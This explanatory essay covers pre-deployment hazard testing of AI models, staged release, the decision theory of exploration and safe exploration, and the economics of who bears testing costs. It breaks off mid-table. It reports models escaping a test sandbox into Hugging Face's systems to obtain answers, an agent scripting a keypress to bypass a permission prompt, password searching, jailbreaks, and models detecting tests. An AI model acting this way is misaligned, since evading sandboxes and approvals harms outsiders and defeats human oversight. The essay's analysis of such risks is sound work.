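# Testing AI Systems for Hazards Before Open Use, and Who Pays for It

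## What it means to map hazards before open use

Hazard mapping means finding out what harm an AI system could do, and under what conditions, before open use, which begins when the general public or any paying customer can have the system. Sometimes the testing itself causes harm. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. OpenAI had run the test without its usual misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capability.

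This raises two questions. The first is whether a developer should test a system before open use, and for how long, given that nobody outside the company benefits from the system during testing. The second is who bears the burden of testing. OpenAI learned something it needed to know about its models, but Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part, had to use its own staff's time to contain the intrusion.

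### The stages of a cautious release

Cautious developers use staged deployment, which means they widen access to a model in steps and decide after each step, based on its results, whether to take the next. The usual order is internal testing, outside red-teaming, a restricted pilot, and then open use, though the steps often overlap and a company in a hurry can shorten any of them. The testing period runs from the first version of a model fit for testing to its open release.

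Internal tests begin while the model is still in training. Much of the effort goes into capability elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance on a dangerous task, so that a low score reflects inability rather than weak testing. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents will fail a chemistry test on them, and the tester won't learn what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Testers therefore remove the safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model, such as trained refusals, misuse filters, monitoring and access rules. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic ran some of its dangerous-capability analyses on a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.

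The test results determine which safeguards the finished model needs. Most large developers have a safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The tests can err. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often apply their thresholds with no safety margin for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or for abilities that improve after the assessment.

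Early in this stage, the company also decides whether its own staff may start using the model. This use, called internal deployment, often begins before outsiders have any access. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from internal deployment for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. For example, the team replayed a week of real coding requests through the model and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

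The most worrying behaviours turned up afterwards, in monitored use by staff. In one case, an earlier version of the model started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve the agent's command when a permission prompt appeared. Anthropic said the 24-hour check missed the worst of these behaviours because its automated auditor had trouble simulating very long working sessions, a small test group could not supply the variety of ordinary use, and many of the behaviours were rare. Monitoring picked up attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 outputs has less than a one in ten chance of containing a single case. Internal deployment produces more outputs, from messier tasks, than a test suite, and what staff find can lead to more training, as it did here. OpenAI has since adopted a similar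 order. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted internal use before wider use inside the company.

Red-teaming means having people or models attack a system or its safeguards to find failures before others do. Companies do a lot of it themselves, but outsiders bring attacks that the builders did not think of. Outsiders also have less to lose from bad news, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but some safeguards take much more effort to break than others. For certain kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed to jailbreak a model (get it past its safeguards) differed by a factor of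 40 between two models released six months apart. Outside attackers can thus roughly estimate the effort needed to break a safeguard, and the developer can decide whether that is enough or the safeguard needs more work.

What outside evaluators find depends on what the developer lets them do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that the best access so far has let evaluators retrain a model on their own data and see the probabilities behind each word of output. It also reports that no company appears to have given evaluators more than 20 business days.

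A restricted pilot is real use by a limited, vetted group before general release. Unlike red-teamers, who try to break the model, pilot users do their own work with it, on systems that the developer did not build and does not control. For Mythos Preview the pilot was Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, for defensive security work. The company later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each time a developer widens access, it has to decide whom to trust next and what warnings to give them. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model in settings where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

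A small pilot with no reports of serious incidents is limited evidence that a model is safe for open use. Outside partners reported no serious alignment incidents in early, small-scale use of Mythos Preview, whereas use inside Anthropic had produced a few dozen significant ones. Nearly all of the internal incidents involved earlier versions, so the model had probably improved. But the outside group was also small, and the way software security professionals use a model is little guide to what a fraudster or a lonely teenager would do with it.

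Pilots are also useful when a model can find unknown security flaws, because a few weeks of restricted access lets defenders patch their systems before attackers get the same tool. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) gave this as the reason for limiting Astra to businesses at first. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow "in the coming days", which leaves little time to learn anything from the first group. Developers can also release a model's abilities in stages. OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced hacking abilities with a small group of testers, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) had announced.

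Open use adds everyone else, including people who lie about their purpose and people with purposes nobody anticipated. At this point, the company can only patch, restrict or withdraw the model. It can do all three if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights it has published for download.

Whether to open a model depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes marginal risk as central to many analyses of release. If a free model can already write the same malware, keeping a new one closed prevents very little. But if ten releases in a row each add a small amount of risk, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, even though the total increase may be large.

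### Three kinds of explorer

People use "exploration" for what AI agents, developers and whole societies do, and arguments about one kind tend to become arguments about another.

An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, explores its surroundings by trying things and observing the results. Anthropic found that when Mythos Preview lacked the password for a service it needed, it sometimes searched for one among the resources it could reach. The agent learns about the computer network it runs on this way, and its mistakes can harm whatever it touches.

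The developer explores the model by choosing tasks, watching the output and forming a view of what the model can do and tends to do. The model need not explore anything itself, as when a tester puts a list of virology questions to a chatbot. With agents, the two kinds of exploration are harder to separate, because a developer who wants to know what a model would do with an open network has to give it something like one. Tighter confinement makes the test safer but less informative. In the Hugging Face incident, a model that a developer was exploring ended up exploring Hugging Face.

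Society learns what a model can do by using it, as schools, hospitals, criminals and software firms find uses for it and other people experience the effects. This isn't a planned experiment, and often nobody records the results. Ziosi and colleagues sort the relevant evidence into data on where companies have built models into products, data on how people use those products, and reports of incidents and wider effects. They describe current monitoring as largely voluntary and fragmented. A harm can therefore happen many times without being reported to anyone who could fix it.

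Keeping these apart helps in assessing a common argument for early release, that developers need real use to learn. They often do, but a developer who releases early for that reason shifts part of the exploration, and part of its cost, to society.

### What exploration costs, and whom it costs

Exploration cost is everything given up or damaged to learn about a hazard, including money, delay, the benefits people go without in the meantime, and any harm the tests cause.

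| Who bears it | What they can lose |
|---|---|
| Developer | Staff time and computing power; slower research; sales lost to a faster rival |
| Investors | Later or smaller returns |
| Testers | Time; the strain of working with disturbing material |
| Pilot users | Damage from a model whose faults are still partly unknown |
| People denied access | The benefits of the model while they wait; protection that others already have |
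| Outsiders who never agreed | Intrusions, clean-up work and other harm from tests that escape |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a large ongoing expense for a company that spends most of its money on computing, and OpenAI acknowledged that the wider security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI at least chose to accept the expense and delays, and it gets a safer product in return.

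The burdens on other people are harder to measure. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms for adversarial testing, among other tasks, and writes wellness standards into the contracts, which suggests that it takes the strain of this work seriously. Access rules also burden the people they restrict. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A hospital security team without access has to wait, even though it has the same unpatched software as a bank with access.

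An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. The hospital's wait is one, and so is the clean-up after an escaped test. The risks that an investor takes, or that a pilot user accepts after a clear warning, are not externalities, because those people had a part in the decision. Externalities can also be good. When OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in widely available software while escaping the test environment, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. Every other customer stood to gain from the repair without having paid for the test.

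Skipping the tests also has a cost, most of which is an externality. This cost is easy to overlook in a comparison because an undiscovered hazard doesn't appear in anyone's accounts the way a testing budget does.

### The case for learning through use

The opposing view starts from the limits of laboratory testing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release can catch certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical settings. The data a system receives will change over time. Users change their behaviour in response to its output, and some use it in ways nobody had in mind. The paper cites Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example of a use that emerged only after deployment. On this view, a long closed phase delays both the benefits and the knowledge that only use can supply.

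The developers' own records partly support this. Anthropic staff found in ordinary work what a dedicated team had missed, and OpenAI used what it had learned from running Astra internally to build the monitoring for the model's public release. Developing and testing models internally also carries risks, and OpenAI conceded after its own accident that these grow as the models become more capable.

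A more exact version of the problem comes from Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Suppose a developer runs a system on one task after another and keeps a list of every kind of failure seen so far. After t tasks there is some probability, R(t), that the next task will produce a failure of a kind not yet on the list. This is the same puzzle as a naturalist's, who has recorded 40 species of beetle in a forest and wonders how likely the next beetle is to be a new one. R(t) can only fall or stay level as the list grows, but nobody can observe it directly. Li and colleagues compute an upper bound on it from the record of when new kinds of failure appeared. The developer picks a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and stops testing at the time T when the bound drops below ε, with the guarantee that

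P(R(T) < ε) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds no matter how often the developer checks the bound, which is useful in practice because a developer eager to release will check it often.

Testers therefore have a principled way to decide when they have done enough, but it has two limits. First, the bound measures only how often new failures occur, not how severe they are. With a tolerance of 0.1%, a system that handles a million sessions could still produce up to about 1,000 containing some failure that no tester had seen, and one of those could be catastrophic. Second, the bound holds only if the test tasks come from the same mix as real use, or differ from it in a known way, and nobody yet has a record of real use for a model with a new ability. This sampling problem is more or less the argument for early release.

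Internal use and pilots can supply part of the sample before public release, when the stakes are much lower and people have a chance to notice what is going wrong. The behaviours that Anthropic's first check missed came to light during monitored use by its own employees, before any outside release. But this kind of testing can't show what strangers with bad intentions will do with a system, or what happens when millions of people rely on it for years.

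For those remaining hazards, the choice depends on what the first public failure would be. If a chatbot flatters its users or botches a refund, the developer can probably spot the pattern and correct it, so months of closed testing would not be worthwhile. But if the system gives someone effective help with a pathogen, the correction comes too late for the people exposed to that pathogen.

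## When exploring first pays, according to decision theory and learning theory

How long to test before acting is an old mathematical problem with exact answers in simple cases. These answers come from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and learning theory, the study of how well and how fast a program can learn from data. The simplest results assume that no single mistake does much harm, and they favour learning through use more than a cautious developer might expect. The answers change a great deal when some mistakes cannot be repaired.

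### When mistakes are cheap

Suppose a company has two versions of a refund chatbot and expects n customers. One version is better by an average of Δ per customer, but the company doesn't know which. Results for individual customers vary with a standard deviation of 1. Under the explore-then-commit rule, the company tries each version on m customers and then gives everyone else the version that did better.

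The usual measure of such a rule is its regret, which is how much worse the company does on average than if it had known the better version from the start. Here the regret is at most

mΔ + nΔ·exp(−mΔ²/4).

The mΔ is the cost of testing, since m customers get the worse version and each loses Δ. The rest is the cost of choosing wrongly. The exponential is an upper limit on the probability that the worse version wins the test, and a wrong choice costs Δ for each of up to n customers. More testing raises the testing cost in a straight line and shrinks the risk of a wrong choice exponentially. The total is lowest when one more trial adds exactly as much cost as it removes, which happens at

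m = (4/Δ²)·ln(nΔ²/4).

With Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 customers, the formula gives about 1,288 trials per version, so roughly 26% of customers take part in the test. With 1,000 customers it gives about 367 per version, or 73% of them, and with 100,000 it gives about 2,209, or 4%. A longer future therefore justifies more exploration in total but a smaller share of the time. When the number of customers falls to 400, the logarithm reaches zero and the formula gives only a token trial, because the company would have too few customers left to make up for the losses during the test.

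These numbers are a rough guide, because the formula minimises an upper limit on the regret rather than the regret itself. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives a sharper formula, which for 10,000 customers yields 677 trials per version, about half as many. Both formulas also require the company to know Δ, which is roughly what the test is meant to find out. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of a fixed exploration phase, along with the need to know n in advance.

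Garivier and colleagues also prove a result that supports learning through use. If the company knows Δ and fixes the length of the test beforehand, its regret grows like 4·ln(n)/Δ. If it can stop the test once the evidence is strong enough, the regret falls to ln(n)/Δ. If it never commits and keeps adjusting which version it shows as results come in, the regret falls to ln(n)/(2Δ). When Δ is unknown, staying flexible again halves the regret of the best test-then-commit plan. These ratios are exact only as n becomes very large. Flexibility helps because an early lead can be luck, and a company that has committed can't respond when later results disappoint.

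So if each mistake does only a little harm, the company should put both versions into use and keep learning, rather than run a separate testing period.

### What irreversible harm changes

That advice depends on later gains making up for early mistakes. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that optimism about untried options, a standard principle of the field, depends on the same condition. When errors cannot be repaired, the paper recommends pessimism, which means doing nothing until there is enough evidence that acting is safe.

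A small example shows the difference. Suppose that releasing a system gains 10, but that with a probability of 2% the system contains a hidden hazard and release loses 1,000 instead. Releasing at once is worth, on average,

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2.

Never releasing is worth 0. The developer could also run a harmless pilot, which costs 3 and catches the hazard, if there is one, 80% of the time. If the pilot finds the hazard, the developer cancels the release. Otherwise it goes ahead. The hazard now slips through with a probability of 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so piloting first is worth

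−3 + 0.98 × 10 − 0.004 × 1,000 = +2.8.

The pilot makes a worthwhile project out of one that the developer should otherwise have dropped. The result is sensitive to the numbers, though.

| Change to the example | Release at once | Pilot first | Never release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10.2 | +2.8 | 0 | Pilot first |
| Pilot costs 7 | −10.2 | −1.2 | 0 | Never release |
| Pilot catches 50% of hazards | −10.2 | −3.2 | 0 | Never release |
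| Hazard has a probability of 5% | −40.5 | −3.5 | 0 | Never release |
| Hazard has a probability of 0.3% | +7.0 | +6.4 | 0 | Release at once |
| Loss is 10,000 | −190.2 | −33.2 | 0 | Never release |
| Loss is 100 | +7.8 | +6.4 | 0 | Release at once |

With everything else fixed, the pilot stops being worthwhile when its cost reaches 5.8, its catch rate falls to 66%, or the loss reaches 1,700. Past any of those points, the best choice is to drop the project. Releasing without the pilot is the worst of the three options in this example, though a developer who finds testing too slow may be tempted to do it. It makes sense only when the hazard's probability is below about 0.4% or the loss is below about 190.

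Being able to undo the harm has the same effect on the decision as a smaller loss. If the developer can notice the hazard after release and stop it at a cost of 100, it does better to release at once and fix what goes wrong.

People who favour early release could object that never releasing a system also does harm, since patients would miss out on any new treatments it could find. Suppose the loss from not releasing is 12. Releasing at once, at −10.2, is then better than abandoning the project, but the pilot is still much better than either, because in most cases it ends in release. The loss from running the pilot, including the benefits that people miss in the meantime, would have to rise from 3 to nearly 16 before immediate release became the better choice. The losses in this example include harm to outsiders, which a developer counting only its own losses would leave out.

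The same arithmetic shows when to stop testing. A second pilot that costs another 3 and independently catches 80% of what the first one missed raises the total value from 2.8 to about 3.0. A third pilot on the same terms lowers it to about 0.7. If the second pilot misses the same faults as the first, the value drops to about −0.2, so another round of testing is worth paying for only if it can find a different kind of fault.

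This assumes that the pilot is harmless. If the pilot itself causes the 1,000 loss in 17.5% of the cases where the hazard exists, its value falls to zero. A test in a sealed environment is nearly harmless as long as the environment stays sealed, because the developer can wipe it and start again. OpenAI's test environment did not stay sealed in July 2026.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests how much the chance to start again matters, using simulated control tasks in which the experimenters can make mistakes harder to undo. As mistakes became harder to undo, every method that learns without resets ended up stuck in a trap, including several designed for safety, while methods with resets kept learning. None of the reset-free methods got stuck in tasks with the same geometry but no irreversibility, which shows that the traps caused the failures, rather than some other difficulty in the tasks.

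### Mapping an environment before anyone has chosen a goal

Explore-then-commit assumes that the company knows what it wants, such as satisfied customers. A developer testing a general-purpose model doesn't know what users will want from it. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) work out how much an agent needs to explore before it knows what it will be rewarded for.

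The agent moves through an environment with S possible states and A possible actions in each. It explores in episodes of H steps, and the environment resets after each episode. During exploration it has no goal and receives no reward. Later someone gives it a goal, which is a rule that assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to each step, and the agent has to find a nearly optimal plan using only the data it has already collected.

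For each state, the agent temporarily treats reaching that state as its goal and learns ways to get there. It then repeatedly picks one of these routes at random, follows it, and uses the results to estimate where each action leads. With these estimates, it can plan for any goal without exploring further.

To find a plan that falls short of the best one by at most ε, any such method needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, and the method of Jin and colleagues comes close to this limit. An agent that knows its goal in advance needs only about SAH²/ε². Not knowing the goal therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about S, the number of states, so an environment with 1,000 states requires about 1,000 times as many.

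In return, the same data serve any number of goals, including those an adversary picks. Exploring separately for each goal would take more data in total than the full map once there were roughly 1,000 goals (ignoring constants and the exact dependence on H). People can put a general-purpose model to far more uses than that, so this is an argument for testing its abilities broadly before release instead of checking the expected uses one at a time.

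The method is efficient because it ignores any state that the agent can't reach with a probability of at least ε/(2SH²). With 1,000 states, 10 steps and an ε of 0.1, that threshold is one in two million. Ignoring such states is fine when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because even a perfect episode earns only 10 and a state that rare hardly affects the average. But the ignored states can include the ones that matter most for safety. If one of them held a loss of 10 million, it could lower the average reward by up to 5 per episode, half of what the best possible episode earns.

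The restarts matter too. Whatever the agent breaks in one episode is whole again in the next, so it can afford to visit everything.

### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that gets no restarts and must eventually act optimally in every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate, including environments that change over time. Formally, the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own value must shrink to zero with probability 1. This standard is more lenient than it sounds because it counts only the value still achievable from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible from there.

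Even so, an agent that meets this standard is doomed. Suppose the agent tries some plan 100 times, with poor results, and gives it up for good. In some possible world consistent with everything the agent has seen, the 101st attempt would have brought the maximum reward forever. In that world the agent never acts optimally, so it fails the standard. To meet it, the agent has to keep retrying every plan forever, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up.

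Some of those plans are fatal. If each attempt at a fatal plan has at least probability p of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that limit is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent avoids eventual destruction only if it becomes permanently unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

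The proof has to assume that no course of action in the real environment gives nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring and stay alive. This assumption seems safe for the real world.

This result applies to agents that refuse ever to leave a possibility untested, so it isn't an argument against exploring in general. An agent that weighs the value of information against the reward it gives up to get it can stop testing. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. One always gives a reward of ½. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other never gives any reward, and otherwise it gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. On a scale where 1 is the maximum reward forever, trying the uncertain button right away is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing,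 one more attempt is worth at most about 0.46. The agent should then take the ½ from that point on, even though the other button may eventually give 1 and the agent will never find out.

One of the three researchers remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it. Similarly, a developer mapping hazards has to leave some questions about a live system open or answer them without experimenting on it.

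### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

An agent can let someone else explore. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that assumes the worst and can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or an existing system that people trust.

The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as evidence comes in. It selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. Then it picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It lets the mentor decide if every plan's worst-case expected reward is zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better than the chosen plan.

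The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as an explosion at a plant. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world perfectly until E first happens and gives zero reward forever after. No observation can count against this model more than it counts against the true one, because E hasn't happened yet. As long as the model stays in the set that the agent considers, causing E has a worst case of zero, and the agent will do something else or call the mentor. If w is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start, then the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

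1 − (1 − β)/w.

Nobody has to tell the agent what E is or that E is bad. This is attractive because the failures developers most want to prevent include some they haven't thought of.

However, the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a thousand, an agent with β = 95% gets no guarantee, because the formula gives a negative number. To reach 99% safety, β has to be 99.999%. A more pessimistic agent also calls on its mentor more readily. And because the theorem doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, the same caution discourages the agent from doing anything wonderful for the first time.

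Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its calls for help become vanishingly rare. But they don't estimate how long this takes, and in general no computer could carry out the calculations. Their approach also needs a mentor who won't cause the disaster.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how much help an agent needs from a mentor. It measures success by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so even an agent that is 99.99% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either consult its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is regular enough for a program to learn under ordinary conditions, the agent can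 also learn it where mistakes may be catastrophic, while asking for help less and less often.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea to environments where actions have lasting effects. Its agent acts on its own when a situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. The total of its mistakes has to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer, because later good performance can't undo an early catastrophe. Most learning theory requires only that the average mistake shrink over time, which allows the total to keep growing.

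An agent without a mentor can still decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, an agent starts with a way of acting that works well on familiar inputs and experiments only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. In practice, it avoids inputs that look too unfamiliar.

### Expanding from what is already safe

People learning dangerous skills usually start with what they know is safe and gradually try more. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a beginner with a model helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by cutting the power.

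"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines a plan as safe at level δ if the agent, whenever it is told to stop, can return to its starting state with a probability of at least δ. Finding all such plans is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper therefore uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which rules out some safe plans but doesn't accept unsafe ones. In simulations that included exploring Martian terrain, the agent explored better than standard methods, which tend to get stuck.

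In one of their examples, an agent can step from its starting point into a second state. It knows there is a way back, but the way back is up in one possible world and left in the other, and each world has a probability of 50%. The step is unsafe because the agent has no single plan that works in both worlds. Similarly, a company can be confident that any problem with its model will have a fix and still have no plan that would work when the problem appears.

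*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) deals with a simpler case, in which choices have no lasting effect on the situation but each one must meet a minimum score. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, needs at least one choice already known to be safe and a limit on how fast the score can change between similar choices. Suppose the score must never fall below 0, a tested choice scores at least 6, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every choice within 3 units must then be safe, even if nobody has tried it. SafeOpt tests choices within this area, and each good result can extend it.

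With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, and it ends up close to the best setting that it can reach safely. It may never find the best setting overall if that setting lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones. Sui and colleagues tried it on choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad guess could be painful. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used it to tune a small drone, starting from settings that already kept the drone in the air.

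Later work extends the approach to agents that move around. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) has a rover explore an unknown map, starting from a set of points known to be safe. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the system always keeps a way back to its safe area that works under every model of its surroundings still consistent with the data. Within that limit, it goes where it is expected to learn the most. Failed predictions are also informative, because they rule out some of the models.

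### How well the theory fits a released model

Staged deployment looks a lot like SafeOpt, with a small group of users as the safe starting set and each wider release as an expansion of that set. SafeOpt's guarantees carry over only if its assumptions also hold for deployment.

| Result | Can the environment change over time? | What has to be safe at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | No | Every option, in that mistakes cost little |
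| Jin and colleagues | No, and it restarts after each episode | Nothing, because the restart undoes all harm |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | No | The home state, with a probable way back to it |
| Sui and colleagues | No | At least one choice |
| Cohen and Hutter | Yes | The mentor |
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes | Nothing, and the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated |

Most of the encouraging results require a fixed environment, and nearly all require a safe starting point, but a released model has neither. Attackers study its safeguards and adapt, and a harmless use may become dangerous when someone publishes a new technique. The only positive result in the table that allows for such changes relies on a trusted mentor and on calculations that nobody can perform.

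A safe starting point is also hard to find. The drone engineers began with settings that already worked. A developer whose model has a new ability can fall back on the previous model, or on one that refuses everything, but would learn little about the new ability from either.

Even with a safe starting group, SafeOpt relies on similar choices having similar results. Nobody has a measure of distance between users, or between prompts, for which this holds. For example, adding a few odd words to a request can make a model fully answer what it would otherwise refuse.

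The return plan that Moldovan and Abbeel ask for fits better where a company can still withdraw its model, since withdrawal roughly serves as one. However, withdrawing the model doesn't undo what users have already learned from it or what its agents have already done.

Human oversight is the closest thing to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues trust a mentor to avoid disaster when the mentor chooses the actions, but they note that the same person might fail to recognise a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions that somebody else proposed. An employee who approves a coding agent's commands one by one might miss such a sequence for the same reason. The employee also can't answer constantly, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell's result would require in the general case.

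Ordinary software companies have a more practical method. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) sets a budget for the total harm a new feature may do. It then calculates how many users can receive the feature at each stage while keeping the chance of exceeding the budget below a chosen limit. The method also takes delay into account, because a company that launches thousands of features a year loses a lot by releasing them all slowly. It would suit an AI model's everyday faults, such as wrong refunds, which appear early and in proportion to the number of users. It gives much less protection against a fault that occurs once in a million sessions and does its damage all at once, because the data from the early stages will probably contain no sign of it.

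For hazards of that kind, a developer has to rely on something like the pilot calculation, and it can't get the numbers for that calculation from theory. In the example, the pilot was worth running at a catch rate of 80% but not at 60%. A developer can estimate its own catch rate only by planting known hazards in models and counting how many its tests find, and the estimate will be too high if the model can tell when it is being tested.

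## Economic models of who pays for exploration

The pilot example above included everyone's losses. A developer deciding for itself considers mainly its own, so it may skip a test that would be worthwhile for society. Economists largely agree that this gap exists but disagree about what to do, in large part because they have different views of how people learn about hazards.

### A developer that bears only part of the harm

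In the example, releasing a system gains 10 but has a 2% chance of losing 1,000 instead. A pilot costs 3 and catches 80% of hazards. Suppose the developer receives the whole gain and pays for the whole pilot, but bears only a share s of any harm. For the developer, releasing at once is then worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 × s = 9.8 − 20s.

Running the pilot first lowers the chance of harm to 0.4%, so it is worth

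−3 + 0.98 × 10 − 0.004 × 1,000 × s = 6.8 − 4s.

The developer prefers the pilot when 6.8 − 4s > 9.8 − 20s, which simplifies to 16s > 3, or s > 0.1875. It therefore pilots voluntarily only if it bears more than about 19% of the harm. This threshold is the cost of the pilot (3) divided by the average harm it prevents (16).

Now suppose that the delay also loses the developer 2 in sales to a rival. The pilot then costs the developer 5 instead of 3, so the condition becomes 16s > 5 and the threshold rises to 0.3125, or about 31%. For society as a whole, the pilot is still worth +2.8 and immediate release −10.2, because the rival gains the 2 that the developer loses. This assumes that the rival's product is just as useful and no more dangerous.

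| Developer's share of the harm | Release at once | Pilot, no rival | Pilot, with a rival | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.8 | +6.4 | +4.4 | Release at once |
| 25% | +4.8 | +5.8 | +3.8 | Pilot only if there is no rival |
| 50% | −0.2 | +4.8 | +2.8 | Pilot |
| 100% | −10.2 | +2.8 | +0.8 | Pilot |

Someone else could cover the developer's loss from piloting. A developer that bears 10% of the harm spends 3 on a pilot and saves itself 1.6, so a contribution of 1.4 would be enough to persuade it to pilot, or 3.4 if it has a rival. Society as a whole would be 13 better off. It is hard to find someone to pay, because most of the people the pilot protects don't know they would otherwise be harmed.

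In practice, other people already bear some of the pilot's cost. If 1 of the 3 is the benefits users go without while they wait, the developer pays only 2 and its threshold drops to 12.5%.

The developer's share also depends on how much it can pay. A company worth 100 can't lose more than 100, so it bears at most 10% of a loss of 1,000, however strict the law is.

### Letting others do the testing

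A developer may also skip a test because it expects someone else to run it. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies several agents who choose repeatedly among the same options. An agent that learns only from its own results has to keep retrying each option, so its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. An agent that can watch another agent explore has regret that never rises above a fixed limit.

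By round t, the explorer has tried every option at least γ·ln(t) times, where γ is a constant. The chance that this many results point to the wrong option falls exponentially with their number, so it is roughly t^(−cγ) for some constant c. If cγ is greater than 1, the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite. The free rider therefore makes a finite number of mistakes on average and does none of the exploring.

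Jung and colleagues prove that if the explorer learns well, a free rider can keep its regret constant by watching only which options the explorer picks, without seeing the results. This suggests that a rival AI developer could learn something about a hazard just by noticing which features a careful developer holds back.

Free-riding is harder when the agents differ. Jung and colleagues use the example of diners who care to different degrees about noise, decor or vegetarian food. A diner who wants to free-ride needs to know the other diners' tastes and how much they enjoyed their meals, and needs to have tastes that resemble a mixture of theirs. AI models also differ, so a developer can rely on a rival's finding only to the extent that the hazard comes from something their models share.

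None of this is harmful if the explorer would have explored anyway, but it becomes a problem when everyone waits for someone else to explore. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2026) studies this problem with a two-period model. In each period, two people choose between a familiar method that yields 0 and a new one that may or may not be good. After the first period, each may see the other's result.

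Suppose a good new method gains 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses 0.5, while a bad one always loses 0.5. A single success then proves the method is good. Suppose also that the second period counts four times as much as the first, and each person always sees the other's result. With these numbers, the model's formulas give the following behaviour.

| Initial chance that the new method is good | How many people try it | How many should, for the best joint result |
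|---|---|---|
| Below 29% | None | None |
| 29% to 40% | None | One |
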